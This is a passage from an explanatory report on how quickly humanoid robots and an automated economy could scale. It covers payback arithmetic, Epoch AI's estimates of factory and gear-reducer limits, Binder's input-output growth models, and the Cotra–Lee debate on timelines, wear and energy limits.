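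Self-driving cars show how long it can take to get from a working prototype to a product. Google's cars were driving on roads in 2009, but Holson couldn't buy a ride in one until 2024. In 2015 the project's leader said the team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son would never need a driving licence. By about September 2026 the project, now called Waymo, operated in 11 cities. Brooks wrote in 2024 that he had rarely seen a new technology go from laboratory demonstration to deployed robot in under ten years.

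The comparison is probably too pessimistic for factories. Dropping a box does less harm than crashing a car, and a factory owner can control the surroundings far more than a taxi company can control a street. Both time lags also come from a period when people did the engineering. Holson's own forecast for home robots fell from at least 15 years to at least six after Physical Intelligence's results.

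### What a slow robot earns

A simple illustration shows what these limits could do to the payback time. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and works three shifts at a job that pays a person $40,000 a year. Give it a quarter of human speed, the fast end of the range in Physical Intelligence's tests, and the same 52% success rate:

value of yearly work = $40,000 × 3 × 0.25 × 0.52 = $15,600

payback time = $100,000 ÷ $15,600 per year ≈ 6.4 years

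Davidson and Hadshar give a figure of five months for a fully capable robot. The illustration applies results from household chores to paid work, so it is not an estimate for any real factory. The table shows how quickly the answer changes as robots improve.

| Speed compared with a person | Success rate | Value of yearly work | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 52% | $6,240 | 16 years |
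| One quarter | 52% | $15,600 | 6.4 years |
| One half | 90% | $54,000 | 1.9 years |
| Equal | 99% | $118,800 | 10 months |

All of these figures leave out installation, repairs, electricity and the cost of anything the robot breaks. According to Understanding AI, a robot's purchase price has historically been well under half the total cost of deploying it, which would push the 6.4 years beyond 12.

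A clumsy robot can still be a good investment if it is cheap enough and its mistakes do little damage. Binder imagines a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock and pays for itself in six weeks. At a quarter of human speed and a 52% success rate, the same robot would pay for itself in under 11 months.

### Why kitchens are a poor guide to factories

Household tests are harder than factory work in some respects, because a factory can keep the lighting constant, deliver every part in the same position and attach the right tool to the robot's arm. Nine hours of training is also very little for a movement that a robot will repeat a million times. Replying to readers of his essay, Brooks said he was disputing the claim that humanoids can take over existing jobs without any restructuring. Binder expects nearly everything to be restructured, so both could be right.

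In other respects factory work is harder. A robot that fails half the time can still produce a good video, but it would halt an assembly line. Conventional machines already do most of the jobs that justify a large effort on a single task, as Understanding AI points out, so people are left with the jobs that vary. Many of those jobs are also long. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step job only 37% of the time, unless it can notice and correct its mistakes. The longest tasks in these demonstrations last minutes, while rebuilding an engine takes hours.

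An industrial explosion would also need robots to construct and wire buildings, repair machines and dig mines. This work varies from site to site, so in this way it is more like housework than assembly-line work. Redesigning workplaces for robots would help least at the beginning, when little of it has been done, so Brooks's objection would apply most strongly to the early humanoids that Davidson and Hadshar expect.

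## 2026: how fast factories and parts could multiply capable robots

Even if engineers overcome these limits and a robot can do almost any manual job as well as a person, manufacturers would still have to build the robots. In April 2026, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Yann Rivière of Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, estimated how fast manufacturers could build them. They start from 2025, when manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids, 81,000 four-legged robots and 570,000 robotic arms.

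Humanoid production had been doubling every six months. Denain and Rivière consider this rate a poor guide to future growth, because production started from a few hundred units and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Production of robotic arms, which have an established market in car and electronics factories, doubles about every eight years.

Humanoid robot shipments have kept growing rapidly anyway. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts shipments in the first half of 2026 at more than 22,000, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports that Counterpoint's count had passed 38,000 by the end of September.

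### What a surge in demand could do

Demand for robots would surge if they could replace manual workers, and money would hardly be a constraint. Epoch AI compares the yearly growth of production before and after six earlier surges in demand to see how manufacturers respond. A multiplier of 2 means that production doubled in a year.

| Product | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Increase in the multiplier |
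|---|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 times |
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 times |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 times |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 times |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 times |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 times |

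Denain and Rivière use a range of 1.4 to 2.2 times for the most comparable cases, leaving out rubber at one end and drones at the other. They don't know whether the range is too high or too low for robots. Wartime governments could order car factories to make tanks, but the profits from replacing manual labour could be far larger than in any case in the table.

In the main scenario, demand surges at the end of 2027, when manufacturers are making about 200,000 humanoids a year. Shipments are roughly on course for that. The 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026 amount to 64,000 a year, and production would have to double about every ten months to reach 200,000 by then. Three years of growth at the historical surge rates would then bring production to 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

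### Factories and gears

Denain and Rivière then check whether anyone could supply the factories and parts. Building a robot factory in China usually takes 10 to 12 months, or six to nine at best. In most Western countries it takes more than two years, though a company can convert an existing car plant in six to 10 months. The Chinese figures matter most for now, since Chinese companies accounted for more than 97% of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026).

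Epoch AI estimates that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas, with 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. It bases the floor space on an Agility Robotics factory, assuming that the factory can reach 60% of its target of 10,000 robots a year. The factory currently makes 150 to 500 a year, so the estimate depends on its output rising at least twelvefold.

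Most parts are plentiful. The main exception is the precision reducer, a set of gears between a motor and a joint. Electric motors spin fast but produce little turning force, and a reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid typically needs 20 to 40 of them, of several types. The scarcest types set the limit:

3 million planetary reducers a year ÷ 6 per humanoid = 500,000 humanoids a year

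The supply of cycloidal reducers, often used in elbows, would also limit production to 500,000 humanoids a year (2 million reducers ÷ 4 per robot). Both estimates assume that humanoids get the entire world supply, so the real limit today is lower. But reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, and Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise output 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

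Better hands could make the shortage worse. The current version of Tesla's Optimus has about 50 actuators (devices that move its joints) in each hand, and Epoch AI estimates that similar designs could at least triple the number of reducers per robot. Adding joints to make robots more dexterous would therefore make it harder to build them by the million, though a company whose robots could manage with simple grippers would avoid this problem.

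Allowing for these limits, Denain and Rivière call 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 "clearly achievable" and 5 to 10 million plausible. They think anything above 15 million would need things to go unusually well. Fortune (2026) reports a lower forecast from the research firm Omdia, which expects that annual shipments could pass one million by the early 2030s.

Even 10 million robots would equal only 0.5% of a physical workforce of two billion people, or 2% if each robot worked around the clock and replaced four full-time employees.

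For these figures, Epoch AI assumes that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion. It mostly sets aside the process that Davidson and Hadshar's forecast depends on, in which AI directs the work and robots build more robots. It expects robots to speed up production after the first few waves. The study is therefore good evidence of a slow start, but it can't show whether the robot doubling time would later fall to a year.

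### An economy that makes its own workers

Binder addresses that later stage in his August 2026 essay. He takes AI-operated robots as given and asks how fast a fully automated economy could grow with today's production methods.

His data come from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. The aluminium entry, for example, shows how much electricity, ore and machining go into making it. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to predict American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. Companion tables list the machines and buildings each industry owns.

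The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the maximum growth rate of an economy that makes everything it needs. With only one product, the calculation would be simple:

growth rate = (output − inputs used up − replacement of worn-out capital) ÷ capital

Suppose that producing $1 of output a year requires 60 cents of physical capital and uses up 50 cents of inputs and 10 cents of replacement machinery. That leaves 40 cents for new capital. If the economy reinvests all of it continuously, it grows at 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or 67% a year, and doubles in about a year.

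A real economy has to expand many industries together, because extra steelworks are useless without extra electricity. The same balance becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists the output of each industry, A the inputs it uses up, D the replacements for its worn-out capital, and K the capital it needs. The growth rate is g. Only one mix of industries solves the equation with every output above zero, and its growth rate is the fastest the economy can sustain.

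The first part of Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), uses 2017 tables for 402 American industries to estimate how fast output could grow. With free labour and factories running their present hours, output could grow at a rate of 0.61 per year, doubling about every 14 months. Today's economy grows far more slowly because, with labour scarce, people consume about four-fifths of its output, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital.

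If robots and computers cost ten times as much as Binder expects, the doubling time at present factory hours rises to just over two years. That is a bigger effect than his essay suggests, since he writes that a tenfold increase would not significantly change the growth rate. Consumption also slows growth. An economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months.

### Why the first doubling takes longer

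The one-year figure applies to an economy that already has the ideal mix of industries. Compared with that mix, the United States makes too many consumer goods and services and too little machinery and metal. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder imagines a planner who steers investment towards the fastest growth without letting anyone's consumption fall. Production of machinery and metal doubles within months because it starts small. Electricity is already a large industry and needs a lot of capital, so its output takes about four years to double and another two to double again.

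The planner assumption is optimistic, since real investors might take time to notice the opportunity and would compete for the same machines and builders. But the result doesn't depend on extreme saving. Electricity production still doubles within seven years with 30% of output going to investment and a one-year construction delay.

Construction delays matter more as growth gets faster, because capital tied up in an unfinished factory can't produce anything. A simple formula in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows by how much:

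growth rate = growth rate without delay × e^(−growth rate × delay)

An economy that would double every year without delays would double every two years with a two-year delay. The effective delay is about half the construction time, because builders add materials gradually. A factory that takes two years to build would lengthen a one-year doubling time to about 19 months. Slow construction is a good reason to doubt doubling times of a few months, but it rules out doubling times of one or two years only if projects take much longer to build than factories do now.

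Binder and Epoch AI agree quite closely about the early years. In Binder's model, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year. Denain and Rivière think production of 5 to 15 million a year might be possible three years after a surge in demand, which would bring the total to a similar level a year later. Binder calls the two paths "broadly comparable" until the wider economy starts to grow substantially. His model then reaches hundreds of millions of robots by the eighth year if factories run around the clock, while Denain and Rivière's projection stops at 2030.

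The agreement doesn't make either scenario likely. Grilo (2026) writes in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". This is fair, and Binder nearly concedes it in the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, writing that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right.

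The tables could also hide a shortage within an industry. One forum commenter suggested that advanced chips would be the main bottleneck, since the sector is very complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the capital needed, and that builders can compensate for long lead times by starting more plants. He admitted that he hadn't investigated in detail and might be missing a bottleneck inside a larger sector.

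### Ten years or fifty

Cotra and Lee disagree much more widely in their conversation in *Asterisk*. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI, which would need no people, will more likely than not arrive within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never arrives at 10 to 20%.

Lee has reported on robots that worked but spread slowly. Six years before the conversation, he watched Starship delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. He suspects that profit margins were thin and that the robots needed too much engineering and human maintenance. He expects humanoids to take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype with all the abilities of a person to 100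 million or more cheap, easily repaired robots.

That is somewhat slower than the production estimates imply. If production reached 10 million a year at the end of 2030 and then doubled annually, manufacturers would have made 100 million humanoids about six years after the surge in demand. Starting from 1.5 million a year, they would need about eight and a half years. Most of the gap between Lee's forecast and Cotra's must therefore come from other assumptions, such as how soon a good prototype arrives and how hard it is to do without people entirely. Cotra also gives weight to the possibility that superintelligent AI skips ordinary robots and develops tiny self-replicating machines, partly based on biology.

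Cotra asks whether it would be right to extrapolate from yearly doublings once everyone agreed that robot bodies were good enough. Lee accepts that costs fall predictably as production grows, but not that reliability improves predictably. Ten years ago Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. In Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), the Chinese manufacturer AgiBot similarly calls building a prototype, mass-producing it and maintaining it "entirely separate challenges". AgiBot, which had made 20,000 humanoids by September 2026, believes it has shown that it can do all three.

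Lee adds that chip factories have probably automated most of their routine jobs and keep people mainly to fix machines. Cotra thinks companies have a strong reason to train AI on those workers' unwritten knowledge, because demand for AI chips is already straining TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. Collier asks about the thousands of obscure parts further up the supply chain, where the rewards are smaller. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over many such jobs at once, much as language models learned to code, converse and write essays at around the same time.

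### Who does the last 1% of the work

Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job with specialised machines and hire a person for the rest. This would keep AI dependent on people, but it might not prevent explosive growth. Binder points out that automation frees workers to do whatever robots can't. If people still had to handle one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. If they had to handle only 1% of tasks, as at the top of Lee's range, production could grow 100-fold, or between six and seven doublings.

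The arithmetic works only if companies can pool the work left for people, which they couldn't do at remote sites such as Lee's Chilean mine. If every mine needs one person, however little that person does, running ten times as many mines takes ten times as many people. Binder's answer is strongest for large factories, where one worker can attend to many machines, and weakest for scattered work such as repairing cables.

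Cotra would expect a longer wait if general-purpose robotics stagnated. Lee would expect a shorter one if the number of humanoids rose rapidly, even if they had poor hands, because people could redesign equipment around cheap and reliable robots. Shipments in 2026 are rising as rapidly as Lee's test requires, but they don't yet show that people will redesign equipment around the robots, as long as most buyers want them for research or publicity.

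### Robots that wear out

A simple model shows why repair matters so much. It is only an illustration, and assumes that owners reinvest all earnings continuously and that a constant share of robots wears out each year:

net growth rate = 1 ÷ payback time − 1 ÷ lifetime

With a one-year payback time and a ten-year lifetime, the number of robots grows at 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 per year and doubles in about nine months. If the robots last only two years, the rate falls to 0.5 and doubling takes about 17 months. If they last one year, each robot earns just enough to replace itself, so the number stays constant.

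| Robot lifetime | Doubling time, payback 6 months | Doubling time, payback 1 year | Doubling time, payback 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 4 months | 9 months | 21 months |
| 5 years | 5 months | 10 months | 28 months |
| 2 years | 6 months | 17 months | Never |
| 1 year | 8 months | Never | The number shrinks |

Repairs have the same effect as a shorter lifetime. Lee imagines a robot that has to return to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor. If each repair cost 2% of the robot's price, a year of repairs would cost slightly more than a new robot, and a fleet with a one-year payback time would shrink.

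But making robots more durable helps little if it makes them expensive. In this model, robots that cost half as much and last half as long double in number twice as fast, because their payback time also halves. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* applies the same reasoning to the whole economy. In an economy that doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years would spend most of its life as a negligible part of the capital stock, so owners would do better with cheaper machines that wear out sooner. Binder combines this with other changes, such as removing offices and returning to older methods that use more labour and less machinery, to reach a central estimate of four to eight months per doubling. He is unsure how much cheaper engineers could make each kind of machine, and his wear rates come from existing equipment, not from humanoids working around the clock.

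### Energy and raw materials

One critic on LessWrong objected that robot factories can't make more factories "out of thin air", and that the prices of energy and raw materials would rise sharply. Davidson and Hadshar had guessed that resources would not be a bottleneck, because people have always got around shortages through efficiency, substitutes and better mining. Another reader answered that for most of history human populations lived at the limit of what their land could feed.

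Binder has firmer evidence on minerals. Mining is only about 1% of output, so it can become much more expensive without greatly slowing growth. He estimates that over the first several doublings, miners would need two to three times as much capital per tonne of copper, nickel, lead or zinc, and that this would barely change the growth rate. Copper becomes a serious problem when the economy is around ten times its current size, because the remaining ore is then so poor that his estimates probably no longer hold. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses, though the wires would be thicker.

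Energy is a tighter limit. A forum commenter pointed out that a solar-powered factory can't double faster than its panels can generate the energy used to make them, which takes about a year with current technology. Another replied that no law of physics requires a year, since some living plants double in a day or two. The objection therefore applies more to Davidson and Hadshar's eventual doubling times of days or weeks than to their starting pace. Oil would run short much sooner than minerals, because building the capital for an economy four times as large would largely exhaust oil reserves. Binder calculates that if that economy also gave up coal and gas, it would take closer to two years than one to double at today's costs.
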